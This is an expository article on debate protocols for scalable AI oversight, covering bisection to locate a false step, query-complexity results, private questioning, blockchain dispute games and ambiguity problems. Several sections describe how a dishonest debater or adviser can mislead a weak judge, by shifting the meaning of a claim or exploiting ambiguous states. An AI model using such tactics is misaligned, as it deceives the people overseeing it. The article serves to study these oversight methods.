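# Debate protocols and query complexity for locating an error in a long computation

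## The task and what counts as a query

A debate protocol is a set of rules under which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a judge who could not settle it alone. The judge may be a person or a simple algorithm, which theory papers call the verifier. Researchers study these protocols as a way to achieve scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems on work that people cannot check in full. Much of the theory concerns long computations and chains of reasoning, where the debaters disagree about the final result and the protocol has to narrow their disagreement to one step that the judge can check.

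Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, disagree about the result of a computation with T = 1,024 steps. Alice claims a state for every point from state 0, the start, to state 1,024, the result. Her states are right up to state 699 and wrong from state 700 on. Bob correctly says that her result is wrong. The judge can check one step. Bob is the honest debater here, meaning that he defends the correct answer and follows the strategy that the protocol prescribes. If Alice's result were correct, she would be the honest debater.

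A state is everything needed at a given moment to carry out the next step. For someone adding up a ledger of 1,024 entries, the state is just the row reached and the running total, and each step adds the next entry. If that person makes a mistake at row 700, the later totals will be wrong even if every later addition is correct. The same can happen in Alice's record. Her state 900 is wrong but may follow correctly from her state 899, which is also wrong. A judge who checks that step would then find no error. In the simplest case, Alice has claimed 325 wrong states but made only one false step, from state 699 to state 700, where the claimed next state does not follow from the claimed state before it.

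### Reading everything, or trusting one adviser

Suppose each state takes S = 1,024 bits to write down. Alice's full record is then about a million bits long, and a judge who wants to be certain must check all 1,024 steps. A single random check finds the false step with probability 1/1,024, so a judge who wants a 90% chance of finding it must check 922 different steps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of an AI system that drafts contracts. Misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions, so every passage matters, but having experts read a whole contract to produce one training label would be far too expensive.

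The judge could instead ask a single AI adviser whether the result is right. An adviser seeking the judge's agreement can invite the judge to inspect the step into state 900. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues compare this to hiring a physicist and paying for answers based on how good they look to a layperson, which rewards lazy and incorrect answers. They expect a reward based on human evaluation to fail in the same way when an AI system knows far more physics than its evaluators.

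Some experimental evidence supports this worry. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked non-experts to choose between a true and a false statement about unfamiliar science and technology, before and after hearing from the AI model Claude Opus 4.5. With one adviser arguing for one of the statements, accuracy went from 51.25% to 48.75%, which was not a statistically significant change. With two copies of the model debating, it rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. The debate group gained about 16 points but started about ten points lower, so it finished only about nine points ahead. A stronger adviser may make things worse. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), earlier experiments found that judges agree more often with stronger advisers and become less accurate as a result.

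These comparisons are somewhat unfair to the adviser, who has to defend the wrong answer half the time. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) makes this objection because a model may argue badly for an answer it would never have given. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) tests a version in which the adviser chooses its own answer. In that version, judges were on the whole at least as accurate with the adviser as with a debate. But when the stronger model had chosen the wrong answer, the weak judge did much better with a debate, and Alice's judge is in that situation.

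### The debate proposal

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems by having them argue against each other. Two agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides who has given the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum. In their example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the passport for Bali won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The judge sees only one branch of the full tree of arguments about holidays, which two strong opponents chose to argue over.

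The scheme rests on the claim by Irving et al. that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, honesty wins under best play, and agents that practise against copies of themselves should move towards it. Irving et al. treat the claim as an empirical one that could fail in a given setting. Even where it holds, it concerns only the verdict. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater usually has many accurate ways to win and can choose among them to convey other things to the judge.

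Alice's best play was to give the true result at the start. Since she did not, Bob has to bring the judge to the step from state 699 to state 700.

### Transcripts, circuits, oracles and complexity classes

To prove anything about such a game, theorists replace the human judge with a simple algorithm and the dispute with a formal computation. The transcript of a computation is the list of what it writes at each step, ending with the output. For the ledger, it is the column of running totals; for a language model, it is the string of tokens (word fragments) the model produces. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) instead uses "transcript" for the messages the debaters exchange, which for the ledger would be their argument about the totals.

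A circuit is a network of gates, each of which combines two bits into one. The circuit's size m is its number of gates. For example, the majority vote of three bits a, b and c is (a AND b) OR (c AND (a OR b)), which takes four gates on an input of length n = 3. Once the value of every gate is written down, checking one gate requires reading three bits, namely its two inputs and its output.

An oracle is a black box that answers questions. Debate theory uses it to represent human judgement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a review of studies on caffeine and learning that must leave out any study with clear methodological flaws. No program defines "clear flaw", so the computation has to query the oracle and accept its answer.

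The notation O(·) describes how fast a quantity grows, ignoring constant factors. A quantity that is O(log T) rises by the same small amount each time T doubles. For example, the base-2 logarithm is 10 for T = 1,024 and only 20 for T of about a million. A quantity that is O(1) stays below a fixed limit however large T becomes.

Complexity classes sort yes-or-no problems by how the resources needed to solve them grow with the input length n. "Polynomial" means bounded by a fixed power of n, such as n², and "exponential" means growing like 2ⁿ.

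| Class | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| P | Problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time | Does this ledger add up to more than a million? |
| NP | Problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that a computer can check in polynomial time | Is there an exam timetable without clashes? |
| PSPACE | Problems that a computer can solve with polynomial memory, however long it takes | Can the first player force a win at Go, with a limit on the number of turns? |
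| EXP | Problems that a computer can solve in exponential time | Does this program stop within 2ⁿ steps, if its memory may grow without limit? |
| NEXP | Problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that a computer can check in exponential time | Can three colours fill a map of 2ⁿ regions, which a short rule describes, so that no neighbours match? |

Each class contains the ones above it. A judge working alone in polynomial time can decide problems in P, and one who checks an adviser's proof can decide those in NP. Irving and colleagues showed that debate between unlimited debaters extends this to PSPACE, though they call the result an analogy and don't expect real machine learning systems to solve everything in that class. The difference between PSPACE and EXP matters a good deal for debate because a PSPACE computation may run for exponentially many steps but each of its states is short enough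 to write down, while a single state in EXP may be far too long for the judge to read.

The 1992 theorem IP = PSPACE shows that a polynomial-time verifier can check any PSPACE computation by questioning a single untrusted prover of unlimited power. The theorem does not hold in general once computations may consult an oracle, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues give this as the reason for making provers compete. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes recent single-prover protocols that work with an oracle if the result survives a small share of corrupted oracle answers or if the oracle has a special algebraic form. Neither condition is guaranteed when the oracle is ordinary human judgement.

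### Four costs under one name

Papers on debate often state their results in "queries", but they do not all count the same thing. One measure is the number of rounds, or exchanges between the debaters. Another is the number of bits the judge reads from the debate or the input. A third is the number of questions the judge puts to human judgement, each of which takes someone's time. The last is the debaters' own work, which includes their computation and any calls they make to the oracle.

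Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain that a debater's call to the oracle stands for the model's prediction, based on its training, of what a person would say. Only the judge's calls go to human raters, so the number of human answers needed for training depends only on those calls.

These costs can differ widely, as the running example shows. Suppose that a person decides whether each checked item is correct, and that one gate produces each bit of each new state. The judge can read everything. Alternatively, the debaters can repeatedly halve the disputed stretch while the judge looks at every state Alice names, or Alice can write down the whole computation and Bob can name one faulty gate in it. The figures below follow from these assumptions by simple arithmetic.

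| Method | Rounds | Bits the judge reads | Questions to human judgement | Debaters' work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read everything | None | About 1,000,000 | 1,024 | Alice computes 1,024 steps |
| Halve the dispute | 10 | About 12,000 | 1 | Each debater computes on the order of 1,024 steps |
| Write a record, name one gate | 1 (Alice writes, Bob points) | 23 | 1 | As for halving, and Alice writes about 1,000,000 bits |

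The counts in the rounds column also depend on how much a message can hold. In the 2026 model of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, each message is a single bit, so Alice would need about a million messages to send her record alone.

With 1,024 steps, the debaters' work is trivial. If the computation instead runs for 2¹⁰⁰ steps, with states of the same size, halving takes 100 rounds and still ends with one question to the judge. But to open the debate honestly, Alice must know the state after 2⁹⁹ steps, which no physical computer will reach by running the computation. Under a theorem that counts only the judge's effort, this debate would still count as efficient.

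Published results also count different things as queries, so the following three can all be true of the same debate. In 2023 Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that, for a large class of computations, the judge needs only a constant number of queries to human judgement. The 2026 paper *Debate is efficient with your time* introduces debate query complexity, the smallest number of bits that the judge must read, and bounds it by O(log n) for problems in PSPACE. This measure excludes the length of the debate and the effort of the debaters. Li and colleagues prove that a search for a flawed sub-claim can require a number of oracle calls exponential in the depth of the argument, and the debaters must make those calls.

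### Three conditions that change the cost

So far we have assumed that Alice's states are exact, that Bob knows where the error lies, and that the step from 699 to 700 is clearly right or wrong. Any of these assumptions can be false in a real dispute.

The states may not be clearly defined. If state 512 is too long for the judge to read, Alice can only summarize it, and her summary may fit many exact states. Barnes and colleagues found this problem in debates about physics problems, where "the displacement of the iceberg" could refer to the ice alone or to the ice and the air trapped inside it. A dishonest debater could use the first meaning to defend one half of an argument and the second meaning to defend the other half.

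The honest debater may not know where the false step is. Bob might have strong grounds for thinking the result is wrong, say because it conflicts with something he can verify separately, and still not know that the error starts at state 700. If he must guess which half of the computation to challenge, he will probably end up at a correct step, and Alice will win.

A single step may also have no definite right answer. Whether 17 follows from 9 + 8 is a matter of fact, but competent readers can disagree about whether a study has a clear flaw. Debate theory has mostly dealt with this by using formal models that treat human judgements as defining what is correct, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes. That paper drops the assumption and allows for a person who carries out a check wrongly. Its guarantees then depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often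 the person performs a check wrongly, and somebody has to supply both error rates for each application.

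## Clearly defined states: halving the computation

When the states are exact and both debaters can compute them, Bob can find Alice's false step by bisection, repeatedly halving the disputed stretch of computation. In each round, Alice names the state at the midpoint. Bob continues with the first half if that state is wrong and the second half if it is right, so the remaining stretch always contains a false step.

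Throughout this process, both debaters accept the first state of the disputed stretch, and the last state is false. This is an invariant, a property that remains true after every round. It holds at the start because state 0 comes with the question and state 1,024 is Alice's wrong result. It continues to hold because a false midpoint becomes the last state of the next stretch, while a correct midpoint, which both debaters accept, becomes the first. The stretch therefore always contains a false step, because correct steps from a correct state can only lead to correct states.

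In the running example, Alice's states are wrong from 700 on, and the rounds go as follows.

| Round | Disputed stretch | Midpoint | Alice's state there | Bob continues with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1,024 | 512 | Right | 512 to 1,024 |
| 2 | 512 to 1,024 | 768 | Wrong | 512 to 768 |
| 3 | 512 to 768 | 640 | Right | 640 to 768 |
| 4 | 640 to 768 | 704 | Wrong | 640 to 704 |
| 5 | 640 to 704 | 672 | Right | 672 to 704 |
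| 6 | 672 to 704 | 688 | Right | 688 to 704 |
| 7 | 688 to 704 | 696 | Right | 696 to 704 |
| 8 | 696 to 704 | 700 | Wrong | 696 to 700 |
| 9 | 696 to 700 | 698 | Right | 698 to 700 |
| 10 | 698 to 700 | 699 | Right | 699 to 700 |

The judge now adds ledger entry 700 to the total in state 699. The sum does not match Alice's state 700, so Bob wins. Alice would have lost whatever midpoint totals she gave. If she had given a wrong total for state 512, for example, Bob would have chosen the first half, which would then have contained a false step. If she had instead defended a correct result with true states, both halves would have been correct in every round, and Bob would have ended at a correct step whatever he chose.

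Each round halves the stretch, so T/2ᵏ steps remain after k rounds. One step remains when 2ᵏ = T, which gives k = log₂ T rounds. If T is not a power of two, k is log₂ T rounded up, so a computation of 1,000 steps takes ten rounds.

Bob can do his part with about one run of the computation. To check a midpoint, he starts from the accepted first state and runs the first half of the stretch, which takes 512 + 256 + … + 1 = 1,023 steps over the ten rounds. The 2023 protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues uses a slightly weaker invariant, that the last state of the stretch does not follow from the first. In their version, Bob reruns both halves each time, which at most doubles his work. They prove that the judge's time is O(S log T), since the judge reads about log₂ T states of S bits each and then checks one step.

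When Bob chooses the second half in round 1, he also concedes that state 512 is correct and can no longer blame an earlier step. Irving and colleagues apply the same rule to a mathematical proof thousands of pages long. A critic who claims that Lemma 23.8 on page 1729 is the first mistake thereby accepts every earlier statement. When the defender shows how the lemma follows from those statements, the critic cannot start rejecting them one after another.

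### Fewer rounds, more to read

Alice can also name several states at once, by cutting the disputed stretch into k equal segments and naming the k − 1 states between them. The stretch begins with a right state and ends with a wrong one, so at least one segment does too, and Bob picks one that does. Each round divides the length by k, so narrowing T steps to a single step in r rounds takes about T^(1/r) segments per round.

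For T = 1,024 and two rounds, each round has 32 segments. Alice first names states 32, 64, 96 and so on up to 992. State 672 is right and state 704 is wrong, so Bob picks the segment between them. Alice then names the 31 states from 673 to 703, and Bob points to the step from 699 to 700.

| Rounds | Segments per round | States Alice names in all | Bits in those states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 1,023 | About 1,048,000 |
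| 2 | 32 | 62 | About 63,000 |
| 5 | 4 | 15 | About 15,000 |
| 10 | 2 | 10 | About 10,000 |

The first and last states add about 2,000 bits to each row. In general, Alice names r(T^(1/r) − 1) states over r rounds, which is smallest for plain halving. Going from ten rounds to five adds only five states, while going from two rounds to one adds 961. The best number of rounds depends on whether it is worse to wait for another reply or to read another state.

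Even simple questions can lead to inconveniently long debates. Irving and colleagues point out that a dispute over the mean of a large data set takes a logarithmic number of rounds, because the debaters must narrow it down to smaller and smaller subsets. The judge must also understand which subset each claim is about. Wider splits shorten the debate, with the trade-offs shown in the table.

### Why debate decides exactly PSPACE

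Halving also explains the theorem that debate between unlimited debaters can decide every problem in PSPACE. A computer whose complete state fits in S bits has at most 2^S different states. If it returns to an earlier state, it will loop forever, because the same state always leads to the same next state. So any computation that finishes does so within 2^S steps, and repeated halving narrows it to a single step in at most S rounds.

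For a problem in PSPACE, S is polynomial in the input length n. The debate then has polynomially many rounds. For instance, a computation of 2ⁿ steps takes n halvings. Each message has polynomial length, and the judge can check the last step in polynomial time.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting the prime numbers below 2ⁿ. For n = 10, suppose Alice claims that there are 173 primes below 1,024, when there are 172. Bob asks how many lie below 512, and she correctly answers 97. This commits her to 76 primes between 512 and 1,024, where there are only 75, so Bob chooses that range. After ten rounds the dispute concerns a single number. The judge, who until then has only had to subtract, tests whether that number is prime. With n = 100, the range would contain about 10³⁰ numbers, but the judge would need only 100 rounds and one test of a 100-bit number.

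Irving and colleagues give a shorter proof, which relies on the textbook theorem that every PSPACE problem can be written in the form "there is an x₀ such that for every x₁ there is an x₂ …", ending in a condition that a computer can check in polynomial time. Alice chooses the value for each "there is", and Bob chooses the value for each "for every". Halving has this form because Alice claims that there is a midpoint such that, for either half Bob chooses, there is another midpoint, and so on. If the number of alternations is fixed in advance, debate can solve only the problems in one level of the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of classes that starts with P and NP and lies inside PSPACE.

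For the converse, we need to show that debate can decide only problems in PSPACE. Take any debate in which both debaters see every message and the messages total a polynomial number of bits, p. The possible debates form a game tree with up to 2^p endings. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2026) note that exactly one debater can force a win. A computer can find which one by backtracking. It follows one line of play to its end, runs the judge's algorithm, returns to the most recent choice and tries the next option. A position on Alice's turn is a win for her if at least one option leads to a win for her, and a position on Bob's turn is a win for her only if every option does.

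The search may take exponential time, but it needs only polynomial memory, so the problem lies in PSPACE. At any moment the computer stores the current line of play, a record of which options it has tried along that line, and the judge's working memory, which it reuses for each ending. With 20 one-bit messages there are about a million endings, but the current line is only 20 bits long.

The converse is older than AI debate. *A Game-Theoretic Classification of Interactive Complexity Classes* (Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor, 1995) cites 1981 work by Chandra and colleagues, who characterized PSPACE by two-person games of polynomial length with perfect information, in which each player sees every move.

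### Questioning the debaters in private

If the judge can question the debaters separately, backtracking no longer works. A debater who sees only part of the exchange must give the same reply in any two situations that look the same to him, even if the best reply differs between them, so a computer searching the tree can't choose the debater's move separately in each branch.

Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian studied this private setting in 1997, with two opposing provers who have unlimited computing power and a judge who asks random questions. *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation* (Kol and Raz, 2014) summarizes Feige and Kilian's results: one round suffices for exactly the problems in PSPACE, and polynomially many rounds suffice for exactly those in EXP. According to *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers*, Feige and Kilian proved that such games can decide every problem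 in EXP, and Koller and Megiddo proved that they can decide only problems in EXP.

| Who sees a message | Rounds | Problems the judge can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | A fixed number | One level of the polynomial hierarchy |
| Everyone | Polynomially many | PSPACE |
| The judge and one debater | One | PSPACE |
| The judge and one debater | Polynomially many | EXP |

The one-round result is a large improvement on public segment-splitting. To finish in one round with that method, Alice would have to name every intermediate state, which means nearly 2ⁿ states for a computation of 2ⁿ steps.

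Kol and Raz then studied protocols with an intermediate number of rounds. For a circuit of size s and depth d, where depth is the number of layers of gates between input and output, their protocol takes r rounds and exchanges d^(1/r) bits, multiplied by a fixed power of log s. If each step of a computation corresponds to one layer, d corresponds to T. The protocol has the same exponent as segment-splitting and uses much of the same method. The provers agree about the input layer and disagree about the output layer. The judge splits the layers in between into about 2d^(1/r) intervals, finds one where agreement turns into disagreement, and repeats. In the last round, a separate one-round protocol handles the few remaining layers.

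The main difference is that the provers don't send whole layers. They treat the values in a layer as points on a low-degree polynomial. Two different such polynomials agree at only a small share of points, so comparing them at one random point nearly always exposes a false layer. The judge gives this point to one prover and gives the other a curve that passes through it. The second prover has to answer for the whole curve without knowing which point the judge will check, so it can't answer truthfully at that point and lie elsewhere. The judge errs with probability at most 1/log s, which is about 5% for a circuit of a million gates.

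The number of bits that private questioning requires depends on s only through its logarithm, so it can stay polynomial even when a single state is exponentially long. Private questioning can therefore reach EXP, where Alice's midpoint might be too long for the judge to read. For a ledger with 1,024-bit states, however, halving requires far fewer bits. It takes about 12,000 in all, whereas with the settings that Kol and Raz choose, the format for a single polynomial in a circuit of a million gates allows for more than 200,000.

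Another, more basic obstacle to using these protocols for AI oversight is that the judge needs a formula for every step, because the polynomials describe how each gate works. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) describe Feige and Kilian's algebra as non-relativizing, meaning the proof does not carry over to computations that consult an oracle. Halving does carry over, because the judge can settle the last step with one oracle query.

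### Cases where the premises fail

Alice can lose a debate even though her final total is right, if she names a wrong state 512. The first half then goes from a right state to a wrong one and the second from a wrong state to a right one, so both contain a false step. Bob can choose either half and win, even if the total he is defending is wrong. Making Bob name states as well would not prevent this, because he could give the true state 512 and keep his own false step in the second half, which the judge would never examine. A win for Bob therefore shows only that Alice failed to defend her computation. The theorem's guarantee applies to a debater who has the right answer and also knows the states that lead to it.

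Errors that cancel each other can escape the search. If Alice adds 9 too much at row 300 and 9 too little at row 500, her totals are right again until the false step at row 700. The total at the first midpoint, row 512, is right, so Bob moves to the second half and never returns to the first. This is harmless if only the final total matters, because he still reaches row 700. Without the error at row 700, the final total would be correct and Bob would have no false last state to start from. But a judge who wants to know whether every line of an audit or a proof is sound needs more than bisection on the totals.

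The debaters must also start from the same state. If Alice begins with a wrong opening balance and then adds all 1,024 entries correctly, every state she names is wrong even though every step is correct. Bob would choose the first half ten times and arrive at the step from state 0 to state 1, where the judge would find no mistake. The judge must therefore check state 0 against the input before the halving begins. In Kol and Raz's protocol, if the provers disagree about the encoded input, the judge looks up the value at the disputed point and uses it to decide the game.

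A harder problem arises when the rules permit several next states. Suppose each step adds or subtracts 1 depending on a coin toss, and Alice claims that the coin came up heads 1,024 times in a row. The chance of such a run is 1 in 2^1,024, but the rules permit each step, so Bob has no false step to point to. Irving and colleagues raise this objection for simulations with random noise, where a dishonest debater could choose the noise so that each step looks plausible but the outcome is extremely unlikely.

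Halving can still test whether an outcome is possible. If no permitted run leads from the first state to the last in the given number of steps, then at least one of the two halves has no permitted run either, whatever midpoint Alice names. Halving fails for claims about what is typical, which are often what people want from a simulation.

One remedy is to fix the random numbers as part of the question, so that each step has only one permitted next state. The theorem then holds, but Irving and colleagues think realistic agents probably could not learn to play the resulting game, especially if the simulated system is chaotic. They also consider letting Bob point to an implausible statistic, such as an imbalance between heads and tails in the coin example, though they doubt that one always exists. Bob could instead present a second plausible run with a different outcome, but a dishonest debater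 could do the same against a reasonable run, and Irving and colleagues left the problem open.

Finally, Bob may not know the true states. If he chooses each half by coin toss, he reaches a single false step with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or 1/1,024. The judge would do as well by checking one step at random without debaters. Partial knowledge is of limited help because one wrong choice permanently excludes the false step from the disputed stretch. If Bob has a 90% chance of judging each midpoint correctly, independently of the others, he succeeds in about 35% of ten-round debates and 12% of twenty-round debates. The proof by Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoids this difficulty by assuming that Bob can rerun the computation, which a debater with limited computing power may be unable to do.

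### Settling disputes over program execution

Bisection is also used outside AI, where the parties often have money at stake. Bitcoin's scripting language is too restricted to run long programs, so two parties who want a payment to depend on the result of such a program have to run it on their own computers, and they need a way to settle disagreements. *BitVMX* (Lerner, Amela and colleagues, 2024) describes a design for this. An operator announces the program's input and result. A challenger who has run the same program and got a different result can start a dispute, which the Bitcoin network judges.

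The program's full memory would be too long to publish at every midpoint, so both parties compute a hash for each step. A hash is a short fingerprint of data that in practice nobody can forge. Each one covers the previous hash, what the step wrote to memory and where the program goes next. If the two runs differ at one step, all their later hashes differ too, even if the errors cancel and the memory contents become the same again. The search can therefore still find the first conflicting step.

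In each round the operator publishes n − 1 hashes that divide the disputed stretch into n intervals. The challenger picks the earliest interval that begins with a correct hash and ends with an incorrect one. Lerner and colleagues give the number of rounds for three values of n, for a program of 2³² (about four billion) steps. The last column follows by multiplication.

| Intervals per round (n) | Rounds | Hashes the operator publishes |
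|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | 32 |
| 4 | 16 | 48 |
| 16 | 8 | 120 |

Each round requires transactions on the blockchain, so saving 24 rounds may justify 88 extra hashes. An operator who misses the deadline for a reply loses the money. Debate theory usually assumes that both sides keep answering, but a real system has to handle a party who stops.

Once the search is over, the operator reveals the details of the disputed step and the challenger says what is wrong with them. The network can then run that one instruction to check whether the operator carried it out correctly. A dispute over what the instruction read from memory is more complicated, because a hash does not show what the memory contained. The challenger may have to demand the record of the earlier step that last wrote the value. If the operator gives a false hash for that step, the two parties have to do a second search.

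In *Proofs of Proof-of-Stake with Sublinear Complexity*, Agrawal, Neu and colleagues (2022) built and measured a related system for Ethereum wallets. A wallet asks several servers for the current state of the blockchain and assumes that at least one of them is honest. Ethereum's record includes a long sequence of committees, each of which signs a handover to the next. When two servers disagree, the wallet takes a logarithmic number of steps to find the first committee on which they differ, then checks the signatures there. For ten years of history, this was nine times as fast as the existing design for such wallets and used 1/180 of the data. Part of the saving came from sending a single hash for each committee instead of a full list of its members.

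## Ambiguous states: why halving can fail

Halving works because Alice names exact states, which Bob can compare with the true ones. In a debate in ordinary language, she can only describe a state, and her description may fit more than one. Barnes and colleagues ran into this problem at OpenAI in 2019, in experiments published in 2020. Two people who understood a physics puzzle argued about it in front of a judge who did not. In free-form debates the dishonest debater often dodged questions, so the researchers introduced rounds in which both sides had to focus on one claim from the round before, much like halving. But arguments were limited to 250 characters, and the dishonest debater could interpret a short claim in whatever way suited the current round.

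In the simplest version of this tactic, Alice argues that Y is true because X is true and X implies Y. But X can be read as X₁, which is true but does not imply Y, or as X₂, which implies Y but is false. If Bob challenges whether X is true, Alice defends X₁, and if he challenges whether X implies Y, she switches to X₂. Barnes and colleagues compare this to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone makes a bold claim and, when challenged, retreats to a modest one that is easier to defend.

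In one of their sample debates, Alice claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). To support this, she says that two primes lie "between 5 and 10". If the range includes 5, it does contain two primes, but adding them to the three primes up to 5 counts 5 twice. If the range excludes 5, she can add the two counts, but the range contains only one prime. Bob can resolve the ambiguity by asking whether the range includes 5.

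The iceberg debate was harder to resolve. The iceberg has a large air bubble inside and floats in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. A floating object displaces its own weight of water. If the ice weighs 900 kilograms and we ignore the weight of the air, the iceberg displaces 900 litres before and after the air escapes. At first, 800 litres of ice and 100 litres of trapped air might lie below the waterline. Once water has replaced the air, the iceberg sinks until 900 litres of ice lie below it.

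| Claim under challenge | What "the iceberg" means in the reply | Displacement before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Its displacement increases | The ice alone | 800 and 900 litres |
| So the water spills over | The ice and the trapped air | 900 and 900 litres |

The ice alone does displace more water than before, but the water level stays the same because water fills the space that the air took up. The tub would overflow if the ice and air together displaced more water than before, but they don't.

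The phrase is also ambiguous because the displacement "due to" the iceberg could mean the volume of ice under water or the amount of water its weight pushes aside. The honest debater could try to explain to the judge that the opponent had changed the meaning, but Barnes and colleagues found that this did not work reliably. They had given up statistical comparisons in favour of quick trials, mostly among themselves, so their examples show that the tactic exists but not how often it wins.

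### One description, many states

Alice can use the same tactic on the states of a computation. Suppose a state consists of the balances of two accounts, and the judge can read only their total. At the midpoint the accounts hold 60 and 40. The second half of the computation pays a bill of 70 from the first account if that account holds enough. It holds only 60, so the bill goes unpaid. Alice claims that the bill was paid, and she describes the midpoint as "100 in total".

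If Bob challenges the first half, she says she meant 60 and 40, which is what the correct steps produce. If he challenges the second half, she says she meant 80 and 20, which would cover the bill. No single pair of balances makes both halves correct, but Bob has to choose a half before she settles on a pair.

With longer states, a description can have far more possible readings. There are 2^10,000 states of 10,000 bits but only 2^500 descriptions of 500 bits. If every state has a description, at least one description must fit 2^9,500 or more states, a number with 2,860 digits. Bob can narrow the readings down with yes-or-no questions, but one of the two answers always leaves at least half of them. If Alice keeps giving that answer, at least 2^8,500 readings remain after 1,000 questions.

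This count does not prove that halving fails, because Bob only needs to know which half is false, not Alice's exact state. In the example with two accounts, he could find out by asking for the first balance.

A short description can be safe even when it fits many states. On average, 2^9,744 different 10,000-bit states share each 256-bit hash, but in practice nobody can find two of them. The hashes in the Bitcoin design therefore commit each party to one run of the program. They would not commit a debater with unlimited computing power, who could search for a second state with the same hash. Hashing also requires an agreed string of bits, which "the displacement of the iceberg" does not have.

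### The argument with a Turing machine

Irving and colleagues limited their claim about exponentially long simulations to those whose states have polynomial size. Barnes and colleagues drop this limit and imagine a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes one memory cell at a time. It runs for 2ⁿ steps, and its state is longer than the whole debate the judge can read. Alice claims that the machine starts in state A, passes through state B at the midpoint and ends in state C, but C is wrong. Both debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob knows every true state.

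In the first round, A and C are exact. The question determines A, and C could be a short final state such as the input followed by Alice's answer, with the rest of the memory blank. Barnes and colleagues assume that exactly one midpoint state, B_A, follows from A and exactly one, B_C, leads to C. These two states differ in at least one bit, because otherwise the correct steps from A would lead to C. Bob can compute both states, pick a bit where they differ and ask Alice for the value of that bit in her B.

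Suppose that B_A ends in 0 and B_C ends in 1. If Alice says that her B ends in 0, it can't be B_C, which is the only state that leads to C, so the second half is false. If she says 1, it can't be B_A, so the first half is false. (Barnes and colleagues pair the answers with the opposite halves, which appears to be a slip.) A one-bit reply is enough however long the state is. Bob's question is also short, since naming one of 2ⁿ positions takes only n bits.

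Now suppose that Alice says 0 and Bob moves to the second half. She describes D, the state three quarters of the way through the computation. Only one reading of D leads to C. But the stretch now begins with B, and Alice has told Bob only a short description and one bit about B. Exponentially many states may fit these, and each leads to a different D, so Bob no longer has two particular states to compare. Whichever bit of D he asks about, Alice may have an answer that fits both the D that leads to C and a D that follows from some reading of B. If he then challenges the stretch from B to D, she chooses a reading of B that leads to a D that fits her answer. If he challenges the stretch from D to C, she chooses the D that leads to C.

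If Bob picks the stretch from B to D, both ends are ambiguous in the next round. Exponentially many readings of the new midpoint may then follow from some reading of B, and exponentially many others may lead to some reading of D, even if no single reading does both. Barnes and colleagues conclude that Bob can't isolate the false half with a polynomial number of questions to Alice.

If the states are exact and the judge can read them, locating an error in a computation of 2ⁿ steps takes n halvings and no questions from Bob. If each state has 2ⁿ bits and Bob asks Alice for every bit of every midpoint, he needs n × 2ⁿ questions. That is about 21 million questions for n = 20 and more than 10³² for n = 100.

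### Weak points in the argument

Barnes and colleagues do not prove that exactly one midpoint state leads to C. That is guaranteed only if the computation is reversible, meaning that no two states lead to the same next state. Adding 5 to a running total is reversible because subtracting 5 recovers the previous total. Erasing the total is not reversible, because any total could have been there before.

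Without reversibility, questions about single bits can fail in the first round. Suppose the second half of the computation only tests whether the midpoint state contains a 1. The true midpoint is all zeros, so the correct answer is no, but Alice says yes. Every state except all zeros leads to her answer, so Bob has no single B_C to compare with the true state. If he asks about the bits one by one, Alice can keep answering 0, because any bit he hasn't asked about could be the 1. He therefore needs 2ⁿ questions for a state of 2ⁿ bits.

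A programmer can repair the premise by making the computation reversible. This works for any computation, as long as the machine records everything it would otherwise erase. Once the machine has copied the answer to a separate place, it can run backwards to clear the record. The computation then starts and ends in states with short, exact descriptions. The record may make the states in between much longer, but the judge could not have read them anyway.

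More seriously, the argument does not rule out better questions. In the example with all zeros, Bob could ask Alice where the 1 is. If she names a position, her midpoint differs from the true one, and he challenges the first half. If she says there is no 1, he challenges the second half. Her reply needs only about n bits, compared with the 2ⁿ bits he would otherwise have to request.

If Bob could ask anything, one question per round would always be enough to choose a half, but the judge might not be able to use the answers at the end. Bob could ask whether Alice's midpoint follows from the first state of the stretch. If she said no, she would be conceding that the first half is false, and if she said yes, the second half would have to be false. Suppose she says yes in every round. Bob arrives at the last step, and the judge asks Alice for the few bits it uses. She makes up bits that lead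 correctly to C. These contradict her earlier answers, but the judge would have to rerun nearly the whole computation to notice. So Bob must ask questions whose answers the judge can use. The argument by Barnes and colleagues explains how the dishonest strategy works, but it does not prove a lower bound on how many such questions he needs.

The debaters can also avoid ambiguity by arguing about single memory cells. In a Turing machine, the content of a cell after one step depends only on that cell and its two neighbours before the step, provided that each cell's content includes a marker for the machine's position. Suppose Alice gives the wrong content for an output cell. She has to say what the three relevant cells contained one step earlier. At least one of these claims must be false, and Bob picks a false one. They repeat this back to the start, where the judge compares the last disputed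 cell with the input.

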